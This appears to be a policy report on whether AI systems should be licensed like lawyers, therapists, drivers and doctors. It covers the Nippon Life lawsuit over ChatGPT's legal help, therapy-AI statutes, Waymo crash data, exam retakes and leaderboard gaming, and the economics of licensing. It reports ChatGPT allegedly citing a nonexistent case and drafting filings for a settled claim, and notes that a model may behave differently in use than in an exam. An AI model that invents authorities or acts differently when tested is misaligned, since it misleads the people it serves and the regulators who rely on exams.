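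Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*, the company acknowledged in its complaint that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but said that the chatbot "has not been admitted to practice law" in Illinois or any other US jurisdiction.

The dispute began with Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024. The settlement was "with prejudice", so she couldn't bring the claim again (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). When she wanted to reopen it, her lawyer declined and reminded her that the settlement was final, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. She then turned to ChatGPT.

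A court refused to reopen the case in February 2025, and Dela Torre started a second lawsuit. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports that by the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had used ChatGPT's help to file 44 motions and other papers in the second lawsuit, plus 14 requests for the court to take notice of certain facts. One paper cited a case that Nippon says doesn't exist. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end Nippon's lawsuit, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

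The worst mistake that Nippon alleges is probably that ChatGPT helped Dela Torre pursue a claim she had already settled, rather than that it invented a case. A competent lawyer would have told her that the claim was over, as hers did. ChatGPT might well have answered an exam question about settlements correctly, but a correct answer gives little protection if the system then drafts whatever the user wants. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) treats the dispute as a design failure, and argues that the line between legal information and unauthorised practice depends on what a system is built to refuse, regardless of its accuracy or disclaimers.

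A chatbot built that way would have saved Nippon some legal fees, but it would also turn away a tenant who has a good defence and can't afford a lawyer. The ban on unauthorised practice gives a court no obvious way to weigh this benefit against this harm, because it includes no minimum standard for the advice and no comparison with what people would do without it.

A US company called DoNotPay sold its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed like a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The order concerns the company's advertising, so even a convincing test against lawyers wouldn't give the chatbot permission to practise law.

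*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

In May 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI system helps businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The firm, not the AI, holds the authorisation, and named solicitors answer for its work. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law because the regulator considered the risk of invented cases too high. These limits resemble a scope of practice. The regulator arrived at them by examining the firm's safeguards rather than by giving the software a solicitor's exam.

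### States that reserve therapy for people

Legislators have written rules specifically about AI in psychotherapy. Nevada's AB 406 took effect in July 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August. A *Bill Analysis* (2026) by staff of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, summarises both laws and an April draft of California's SB 903. The board's second *Bill Analysis* (2026) covers the bill as of 2 July.

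| Use of AI | Illinois | Nevada | SB 903, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with a client as therapy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only with a licensed professional's review and approval, or with FDA clearance for that use |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Only with a licensed professional's review and approval | Forbidden as part of care | Only with a licensed professional's review and approval |
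| Detecting emotions | Forbidden | Not listed separately | Only with a licensed professional's review and approval |
| Scheduling and billing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The Nevada law also applies to developers, who may not program a system to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice or represent that it can provide such care. The Illinois law forbids anyone to offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, but the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) notes that the law doesn't apply to physicians, so psychiatrists are exempt.

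A company couldn't offer a chatbot as therapy in Illinois or Nevada even if it matched licensed therapists in a large trial, because the two states' laws include no test by which an AI could qualify.

SB 903 came closest to giving AI a route to permission. The April draft made an exception allowing AI to converse with clients if it was consistent with FDA guidance on clinical support software or low-risk wellness products, many of which the FDA doesn't review. By July, the exception required the tool to have FDA approval or clearance for therapeutic conversation and to comply with federal health privacy law. A company could therefore have earned permission with evidence. At first, though, no chatbot would have qualified, because the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device.

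After further amendments on 21 August, SB 903 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom found the restrictions too broad and objected in particular to making professionals directly approve routine screening results. The veto did not let AI practise therapy alone, because Newsom signed another bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licence holders.

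Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote SB 903, justified it by saying that AI can't replicate a therapist's clinical judgement, training and human instincts, and that it doesn't carry a licensed professional's legal and ethical responsibilities. His office concluded in a press release that AI can be a tool for professionals, but "it cannot be the professional itself". Researchers can at least partly test the claim about judgement, and a law that relied on it ought to include some way of responding to good results, though no test score could rebut the claim about responsibility.

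Utah instead allows mental health chatbots. Its HB 452 requires them to disclose that they are AI, protects users' personal information and restricts advertising. It also gives a company a defence to liability if it meets certain conditions, including having a written policy with procedures for testing that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. This is a comparative standard, but the statute gives no margin or method for the comparison, and the company does the testing. Applying the standard would also require an estimate of how much risk ordinary therapy carries.

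Laws that reserve therapy for licensed professionals are also hard to enforce against a general chatbot that never claims to be a therapist. The April draft of SB 903 counted emotional support, reassurance and empathy in a professional setting as psychotherapeutic communication. The July version dropped that wording and excluded guidance on general well-being. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that comforts someone after a divorce, even if the person relies on the chatbot every night.

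The California board also couldn't tell whether it or the medical, psychology or nursing board would investigate a chatbot that offered therapy without naming a profession. It had received a few complaints about AI in the past year, but its examples all concerned human therapists. One used AI to write notes after the client had refused consent, another pasted a client's personal details into an AI tool, and a third used AI to guide a session. A board that relies on complaints about its licence holders will learn little about people who never saw a licensed therapist.

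### The careful and competent driver

The driving test for humans checks minimum competence. In Britain, a candidate can pass the practical test with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious or dangerous one. The examiner watches for about 40 minutes and never sees most of the situations the driver will meet. As with medical graduates, the licensing authority assumes that someone who handles a roundabout and a parked van sensibly will also cope with something the test didn't include, such as a fallen tree.

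Regulators don't put automated cars through the driving test that people take. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for it, called the "authorised self-driving entity", which must be of good repute, financially sound and able to keep the vehicle up to standard. The character check therefore applies to the company rather than the driver. A person sitting in the car while it drives itself is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

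The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The first aim is mostly a minimum standard, though it is worded as a comparison. In Britain it is already an offence to drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, so the Act holds the machine to the standard that every human driver is supposed to meet. That is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. It is also harder to express as a number, because crash records don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

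The second aim requires comparing the roads with and without the new vehicles. An automated taxi contributes more to this aim when it replaces a tired driver's trip home than when it replaces a bus journey, even if it drives equally well on both trips.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it can operate. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. It also said it would bring forward pilots of taxi and bus services with no safety driver to spring 2026 and aim to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

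### Driverless taxis and human drivers

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other US cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. It analyzes 11 types of crash separately, which makes a dangerous weakness in one type easier to spot than it would be in a total. Waymo reports 79% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

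In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, released its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and period. It counts crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
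|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| Injury crashes, all four cities | 81% lower |

The Austin figure rests on a relatively small sample. Overall, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Waymo rate comes from only 64 crashes, whereas the human rate would have produced about 200 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, so the advantage is much too large to be luck. The insurers' researchers chose their own method and reached a figure for injuries similar to that in Waymo's study, but theirs isn't a fully independent replication because it examines Waymo's cars over many of the same miles.

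Both comparisons are with ordinary human drivers, including impaired and drowsy ones, so they don't directly show that Waymo's cars would meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. To beat Waymo's cars, careful and competent drivers would need a crash rate below about a third of the average. That seems hard to achieve, although nobody has measured their crash rate separately. Data from British roads would also be needed, because the result differs so much between Phoenix and San Francisco.

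Deaths are too rare to compare over 50 million miles. US drivers have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles of human driving would result in fewer than one on average. Driverless taxis would have to travel about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below one per 100 million miles.

### Counting miles and counting advice

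Even these crash rates took a lot of work to produce. Companies had to report minor incidents that human drivers rarely would, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then read the descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Some of those judgements may be wrong, but errors would explain the whole difference in crash rates only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes.

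Waymo was the only company whose crash rate could be calculated, because it volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but without their mileage nobody can tell which was safer. Regulators who want a comparison for AI doctors or lawyers would therefore need companies to report how many people their systems advised, as well as how many complained.

Human and machine performance is still easier to compare in driving than in giving advice. An odometer counts miles automatically, and a mile in Phoenix is roughly the same task for a person and a machine. A crash happens at a definite time, usually leaves damage and often involves someone with a reason to report it.

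Legal advice has no standard unit like the mile, since one conversation may settle a parking fine and another may decide who gets custody of a child. Experts also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as the bar exam's graders often did on its longest tasks. The harm from a badly drafted will may appear 20 years later, after the client has died. Results don't reliably measure the quality of advice, because a client can lose despite good advice, and can win despite bad advice or ignore it. Medical records help with some of these problems, but a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never appear in a clinic's records, or may appear months later with no mention of the chatbot.

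Researchers could have experts review a random sample of conversations, but they would need a similar sample from human lawyers, whose conversations with clients are confidential. Relying on visible failures would give a distorted picture. The Nippon dispute is visible because it left dozens of filings in a public court record, but there would be no filing if a chatbot persuaded someone with a strong claim to drop it.

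## Where a model differs from a licensed person

A medical board that licenses a doctor expects the same person to practise for the next 30 or 40 years, see a limited number of patients, have needed only a few attempts at the exam, and fear losing the licence. Boards rarely have to think about these expectations because nearly every human applicant meets them, but an AI model may not. A regulator could deal with most of the differences by changing what the licence covers or how the exam works. Some differences make a model easier to examine than a doctor.

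### What the licence should name

A language model lacks the stable identity of a doctor, who is still the same licensee after reading a new guideline and moving to another hospital. The model's developer may retrain it, a software supplier may give it new instructions, and many products may use it at once. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* notes that one company may build the foundation of a product, a second may fine-tune it, and others may add plug-ins, with no clear regulatory accountability.

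A regulator could attach the licence to any of four things.

| What the licence names | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One test could serve many products | Instructions and tools change how the model behaves |
| The configured system, meaning a model with its instructions, tools and filters | Examiners test what patients will use | Almost any change produces a new system |
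| The function, such as renewing prescriptions | The work is narrow enough to test thoroughly | Different software may perform it very differently |
| The company | It outlasts its products, and a regulator can fine it | Its record doesn't show that its newest product is competent |

A licence for the model alone would be the least useful, because a short instruction can substantially change a chatbot's replies, as it did in the test by Hua and colleagues.

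*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) takes the narrowest view of a function, classifying a particular action on a particular task within its workflow. The same software might have permission to prepare a refill order for a doctor to release, but not to release it. An "automation scope of practice" would record each permission and its operating conditions, and the clinic would withhold or suspend the action when those conditions weren't met. If the permission depended on a pharmacist checking every order, for example, the clinic would suspend it on days when the pharmacist was away.

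*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies because models change too quickly to be a lasting unit of regulation. It concerns the most advanced general models, but its argument about change also applies to medical products. A company can also answer a complaint years after retiring the model involved, but even a well-run company can release a chatbot that misses sepsis.

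A regulator could issue the licence to the company, limit it to a particular function, and require the configured system to pass the test. Utah's agreements already name a company, a product and a function. A full licence would also have to name the version that passed.

A licence for an AI system would also have to cover any other agents the system uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority each acts under, whereas a corporation must register a subsidiary. If a licensed assistant passed a patient's blood test results to a temporary agent running on a cheaper model, the patient would get an interpretation under the licensed assistant's name from software that no examiner had tested.

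In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call a reliable link between each of an AI's actions and the people behind it "thin" identity. They argue that a licensing system needs this link so that consumers can check that a system's maker holds a licence and governments can trace unlicensed systems to their makers. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In a clinic, each answer could carry a licence and version number, much as a prescription carries the prescriber's name.

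A model has no fixed identity, so it cannot earn a licence once and keep it for decades. A stated version can still be licensed, but only if someone decides what happens when the version changes.

### When an update needs a new test

The FDA already accepts plans that list future updates to medical devices. Its final guidance on these plans, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explains when a change still requires a new application. But a company can't plan for every change that a supplier makes to the language model its chatbot uses.

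*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital run a new audit after any "material" version change, and concedes that this will be hardest where vendors update often. The size of a change doesn't reliably show whether it is material, because a developer can rewrite thousands of lines of billing code without affecting any diagnosis, while one new sentence in the model's instructions may change how every conversation begins.

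The change's effect on the system's answers is a better guide. Suppose an examiner keeps 5,000 secret cases and runs both the old and the new version on them. Each version gets 100 wrong and scores 98%. If 60 of the new version's errors are on cases that the old version got right, the update has corrected 60 errors and introduced 60 others. The total score would not show this, but physicians could review the 60 new errors and decide whether any would be dangerous. The examiner should also run the old version twice, because some answers change between runs of the same software.

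Every change that could affect clinical answers should get this automatic check. A full exam makes sense when a company replaces the underlying model, adds a function or a new group of patients, or when the model fails the check. The check should compare each new version with the one that earned the licence as well as the previous one, to prevent a gradual decline.

A rule that requires approval for changes to a licensed model needs an examiner who can respond within days. If approval took three months, companies would delay corrections that patients need.

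### One mistake in every copy

Suppose 10,000 patients have a condition that 2% of doctors always miss. If each patient sees a different doctor, the doctors will miss it in about 200 patients, usually between 170 and 230.

Now suppose a single model sees all 10,000 patients, and there is a 2% chance that it always misses the condition. The expected number of missed patients is again 200, but the model will miss either none or all 10,000. A regulator who looked only at average error rates would see no difference between the model and the doctors.

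However, the company can correct every copy of the model with one fix. If it discovers the error after 1,000 patients and corrects it immediately, the expected number of missed patients falls to 2% of 1,000, or 20, which is a tenth of the doctors' figure. Correcting 2% of a country's doctors would take longer, because a licensing board would have to find them and persuade each one to practise differently.

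How a model compares with a doctor depends on how soon someone notices their errors. Doctors often notice a colleague's error when they see the patient next and make the correct diagnosis. If one model diagnoses every patient in a district, there may be nobody to correct it, and if it misses every case of a disease, the records will look as if the district doesn't have the disease. A health service could guard against this by sending a random sample of patients to human doctors.

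An error that happens every time is also the easiest kind to find before release. A single realistic case of the condition would reveal it, if the examiner thought to include one. With doctors, examiners would have to give that case to every candidate to find the 2% who miss it.

Real models fall between these extremes, because they make many of their errors only some of the time. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) found that the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Such errors affect only some patients, as doctors' errors do, and a patient who asks again may get the right answer.

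### Whether another model would catch it

Second opinions protect patients when the two advisers make different mistakes. If two doctors each miss a condition in 2% of patients who have it, independently of each other, both will miss it in about 4 of every 10,000 such patients. If a model always misses the condition, a second copy of the model will miss it too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A hospital that had ten copies of a model vote on a diagnosis might therefore get little more than one independent opinion.

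Models from different companies are more varied, but they still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on general-knowledge questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

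The ClinEdge researchers found a similar pattern in medicine. They gave seven systems 32 difficult cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images, and all seven failed the same 11. If their failures had been unrelated and the cases equally hard, they would have had only about six failures in common. In most of the multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. But the researchers had chosen cases to be hard to solve by pattern matching, and they may sell evaluations based on the set. They also didn't test doctors on the cases, so doctors' failures might have overlapped just as much.

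Jo (2026) similarly objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how alike models seem depends on what a researcher counts as independence and which models and questions they include. If nearly everybody finds the same wrong option tempting, models will agree on it far more than a third of the time without sharing any special flaw. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are harder.

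A doctor is probably a better check on a model than another model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. The benefit depends on the doctor and the model forming their views separately. In an analysis of 58 cases from a different trial, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. Doctors can be influenced too. In a further trial, incorrect advice from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the doctor record a diagnosis before reading the model's.

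Buying the model with the highest score may be sensible for each hospital, but if they all buy the same one, a single flaw can affect them all. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgements. Regulators can reduce the risk from a shared flaw by limiting how many patients a newly licensed system may see and raising the limit as evidence accumulates. A limit would also delay any benefit, so the case for it is weakest where patients would otherwise see nobody.

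### Many attempts at one exam

A human candidate can take each Step of the USMLE at most four times. The exam's governing committee lowered the limit to four to protect its integrity and to match most state boards more closely. Four attempts take a person years, but a company can produce 20 slightly different versions of a model in a week.

A version of a model whose true score is one standard error below the pass mark has about a 16% chance of passing. If a company submits 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84^20, or about 97%.

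| Number of versions submitted | Chance that at least one passes if each is one standard error below the pass mark | Same chance at two standard errors below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The company could then put the passing version on sale, although it is no better than the 19 that failed.

Errors in exam results are close to independent across versions only if each version gets new questions. If near-identical versions all answer the same questions, most will pass or fail together, so the company is less likely to get one through by luck. But the company then learns which versions do well on those questions and can adjust later versions to do better on them.

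Companies have already made repeated attempts at a public ranking, Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous replies from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies withhold scores they didn't like. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise, but that doesn't explain the gap between the identical copies.

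The most obvious remedy is to keep the exam questions secret. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As its share of the training data rose from none to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. But it is difficult to keep questions secret from a model's maker, because when the model runs on the company's servers, the examiner has to send every question there. The ClinEdge researchers keep 28 of their 32 cases unpublished, but they gave the cases to commercial chatbots through the public websites. To keep questions secret, an examiner would have to run the model on computers separate from the company's, or have an enforceable agreement that the company won't store or study the questions.

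A limit on exam attempts would have no effect if each new version of a system counted as a new candidate, so it should apply to the company and to everyone who submits a system built on the same model for the same function. Singh and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena allow perhaps three private versions at a time and publish every score permanently. A licensing authority could do the same, so that a hospital could see, for example, that a product had passed on its eighteenth attempt.

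Examiners could also raise the pass mark for companies that make many attempts. They would have to raise it by about 1.4 standard errors, or 7 points on Step 2 CK, to keep the weak version's overall chance of passing at 16% across 20 independent attempts. A better solution for software is to make the exam much longer. An exam 16 times as long, which no human candidate could sit through, would have about a quarter of the standard error. The weak version would then be four standard errors below the pass mark and would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing even in 20 attempts. But such an exam would need a very large bank of secret questions, which someone would have to keep replacing.

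The examiner should be independent of the company, take a copy of the exact version that the company intends to sell, and check later that patients are using that version. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version ranked on Chatbot Arena was the one available to the public. So repeated attempts are a serious problem only if the licensing authority lets companies test themselves and choose which results to report.

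### Suspension without a career to lose

A doctor who loses a licence also loses an income, a reputation and perhaps the use of ten years' training, so doctors have a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. A chatbot has no comparable career to lose, and a board that suspends one chatbot doesn't make others more careful.

Discipline can still deter the company, but the effect depends on how much the company has to lose. A start-up with one licensed product could lose its whole business, while a large technology company might lose a tiny share of its revenue and treat an occasional suspension as a cost of business. Arbel and colleagues add that the people behind a system may be outside the country, impossible to find or too poor to pay. The founders of a failed start-up can also open another company.

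Character checks have to apply to people too. Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's model bill would require criminal background checks for the company's responsible official, its medical director (a licensed physician who oversees safety) and anyone who owns at least 10% of it. A criminal check wouldn't show that an owner's previous company had lost its licence for hiding injuries, so a regulator would have to ask about that separately. A model may also behave differently in use than in an exam, so good behaviour in an exam can't replace these checks.

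Nonalgorithmic objects that a physician's licence binds someone whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, while the bill's licence binds a company. The bill's medical director has a career to lose, but holding the post would not by itself make that doctor professionally liable for what the AI tells patients. Legislators could restore some of the personal deterrent by making the director's licence depend on honest safety reports, but that would be fair only if the director had the power to stop the system.

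Arbel and colleagues want the law to deter AI agents directly. They argue that an employer can't foresee or prevent everything an employee does, which is why the law also punishes employees, and that the same will be true of capable AI agents. Under their proposal, AIs would run a new kind of corporation, owned by people, that holds money and computing power. A fine would leave the corporation with less of both to pursue its goals. Even if this worked for agents that manage businesses over long periods, it hardly applies to a chatbot that renews prescriptions one patient at a time, because the company that runs the chatbot can change it.

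Suspension also removes a dangerous practitioner. Software has an advantage here because a company can switch off every copy on its servers within minutes, although nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. When a board suspends one doctor in a city, patients go to another, but suspending a system that treats most of a rural county could leave residents with no one to treat them. The Cicero bill would make companies plan for closure and transfer patient records within 72 hours, but patients would still need care. Regulators might therefore hesitate to suspend such a system even with good evidence against it.

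A model has no career to lose, so it lacks much of what makes discipline work on doctors. Pressure on companies and their officers only partly replaces this, so a regulator would have to rely more on monitoring and quick withdrawal.

### A residency that teaches nothing

In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, published with Bressman and colleagues' proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye write that generative AI may make mistakes like a person's, through lack of knowledge or lapses in judgement. When a senior doctor corrects a resident's lapse, the resident usually does better with the next patient. Correcting a model normally affects only that conversation, unless the company stores the correction, changes the instructions or retrains the model.

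Supervised practice is still worth requiring for a model, but as a long exam with real patients rather than as training. This exam is easier to interpret for a model that doesn't learn than for a resident. After 1,000 reviewed cases, the model's first case is as informative as its last, whereas a resident's early cases are weaker evidence of their ability at qualification because they have improved since.

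This advantage disappears if the company improves the system during the trial. Suppose the system completes 250 cases without serious harm, but the company installs a major update after the first 200. Only the last 50 cases test the version it wants to release. After 50 clean cases, the true rate of serious harm could still be nearly 6%, about five times the upper limit after 250 clean cases. The company should be free to make the update, but the supervisors should then restart the count unless the retest shows that the update changed very little.

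### Several professions in one conversation

A US doctor's licence, which NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026) calls "undifferentiated", covers all of medicine, but it doesn't allow a doctor to practise law.

A general model is not confined to one profession. Someone with a back injury might ask about painkillers, then ask whether an employer may dismiss them for missing work, and then say that life no longer seems worth living. Within a few minutes, the conversation moves from medicine to law to psychotherapy. In the US, three separate authorities might have an interest in it, and none of them would have tested how the model handles the whole conversation.

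A developer can make a product decline questions outside its licensed scope, and examiners can test whether it does. But declining every such question would be dangerous. A prescription assistant that ignored a remark about suicide because it had no licence for therapy would be worse than one with no scope limits. Every licence, however narrow, would have to cover recognising an emergency and getting the person to someone who can help.

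Breadth can also benefit patients. A doctor may prescribe sleeping pills without learning that the patient's insomnia began with an eviction notice, while a consultation with a model that also covers housing law may bring this out. Regulators could allow a model to give general information in several fields but permit protected acts, such as prescribing, only if it has passed a test for them. A single licence to do everything would require evidence in every profession, and no existing board can judge all of it.

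### Where a model is easier to examine

Human exams are short because people get tired and examiners are expensive. An AI model can take a much longer exam. One of the datasets that Kim and colleagues used contains answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions each, or about 4.2 million answers. An examiner could also test a model on hundreds of simulated emergencies and thousands of rare diseases without putting a patient at risk. Grading open-ended answers would still take experts a lot of time.

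Examiners can also give a model the same case several times, changing one detail each time. They might make the patient older, poorer or less fluent in English and check whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. A doctor would recognise the case by the third version. In the ClinEdge study, six cases appeared both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. A system passed one form and failed the other in 16 of 42 comparisons, so examiners should vary the form of a question as well as its content.

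A model doesn't get tired. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. An exam taken when a doctor is rested doesn't show how that doctor performs at the end of a night shift. But Amoei and colleagues also cite research in which models' accuracy changed when the same clinical facts were presented in a different order, a weakness that examiners would have to test for separately.

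After the exam, a company can log all of a model's conversations and decisions, whereas medical boards mostly learn about doctors from complaints, lawsuits and the doctors' own notes. With complete logs, an inspector investigating one missed case of meningitis could search for every other patient who described a stiff neck and fever, and find out within hours whether the model had made the same mistake before. If the company had also kept that version of the model and its settings, the inspector could run those cases again.

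The logs contain only what patients told the system and what it replied. To find out what happened to the patients afterwards, someone has to match the logs with hospital and death records, which requires access to those records and strong privacy protection. A regulator would also need staff to read the logs and do the matching.

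## Arguments for and against licensing AI as a professional

Economists debated whether licences help or harm the public long before anyone proposed licensing software. Supporters usually argue that licences protect buyers who can't tell good work from bad, as many patients can't when they read a chatbot's advice. Critics reply that licences keep out competitors and raise prices. Both arguments rest on assumptions about human practitioners, and some of those assumptions don't hold for a program that a company can copy.

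### Leland's case for a minimum standard

In 1979, the economist Hayne Leland modelled a market in which sellers know how good their work is but buyers don't. Buyers pay what average work is worth to them, so good and bad sellers charge the same price. The best sellers can earn more elsewhere, so they leave. Average quality then falls, so buyers offer less and more good sellers leave.

In a simplified version, 100 health advisers range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each point of quality makes an hour of advice worth $1.50 more to a patient and adds $1 to what the adviser could earn per hour in another job, so every adviser is worth hiring. Patients outnumber advisers and bid the price up to what they expect an hour to be worth. With all 100 advisers working, average quality is 50 and the price is $75, so everyone above 75 quits. The average drops to 37.5 and the price to about $56, more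 advisers quit, and eventually the market disappears.

Now suppose a licensing authority bars everyone below a floor.

| Floor | Advisers who stay | Average quality | Price per hour | Value to patients minus advisers' other earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | $0 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | $60 | $800 |
| 34 | 66 | 67 | about $100 | about $2,200 |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | $120 | $1,600 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | $135 | $900 |

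A floor of 34 raises the average just enough to keep the best advisers, and any higher floor only removes others whose work was worth paying for.

In Leland's full model, the price also depends on how many sellers there are. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which works through the equations, some minimum standard is always better than none when buyers can't judge quality at all. Licensing helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, keep buying when the price rises, and can get better quality at little extra cost. That last condition is doubtful for doctors, according to the blog. The condition may fit software better, because a company pays for an improvement once and then copies it.

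Some historical evidence supports minimum standards. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) summarises a study of milk inspections and deaths in American cities between 1880 and 1910, and describes it as the first evidence that minimum standards can improve consumers' health when quality is hard to assess before purchase. Milk, however, is much simpler than medical advice, and an inspector can test a sample of it.

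Leland's conclusion also depends on better sellers having better alternatives outside the market. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger assumed instead that sellers' opportunity costs fall as quality rises, and found that licensing was no longer always desirable. AI companies may be closer to Metzger's assumption. If the developer with the best model also has the most customers and the lowest cost per conversation, it has no reason to leave the market when the price falls.

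Patients may also have other ways to learn about quality. A few researchers can test the ten most popular chatbots and publish the results, which nobody does for every doctor in the country. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification, where practical, would probably be a better remedy than licensing. Certification would still have to measure the right skills, and a high score on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot handles a patient who describes a problem vaguely.

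### Monitoring, unlicensed use and access

Supporters of licensing AI also value continued monitoring after the test. Rittenberg and colleagues see a licence as more flexible than current regulation because it allows continuous evaluation. Julia Hinkley of Penn LDI, quoted in Pearson's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*, similarly praises the combination of practice standards and ongoing surveillance.

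A device regulator can also monitor products over time. The Cicero Institute describes the yearly reports in its bill as consistent with the FDA's practice of following a device through its whole life. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of risk, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. This request suggests that the agency can check products more than once. A licence mainly adds authority over practice. For example, a board could let a system renew a prescription but not write the first one.

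The Cicero Institute argues that consumer health apps already reach the public with no oversight, and that a licence would bring them under supervision. This is a strong argument, because the apps will exist whether or not medical boards approve of them. But the institute's own bill exempts advice on non-critical conditions, so many of these apps could remain unsupervised.

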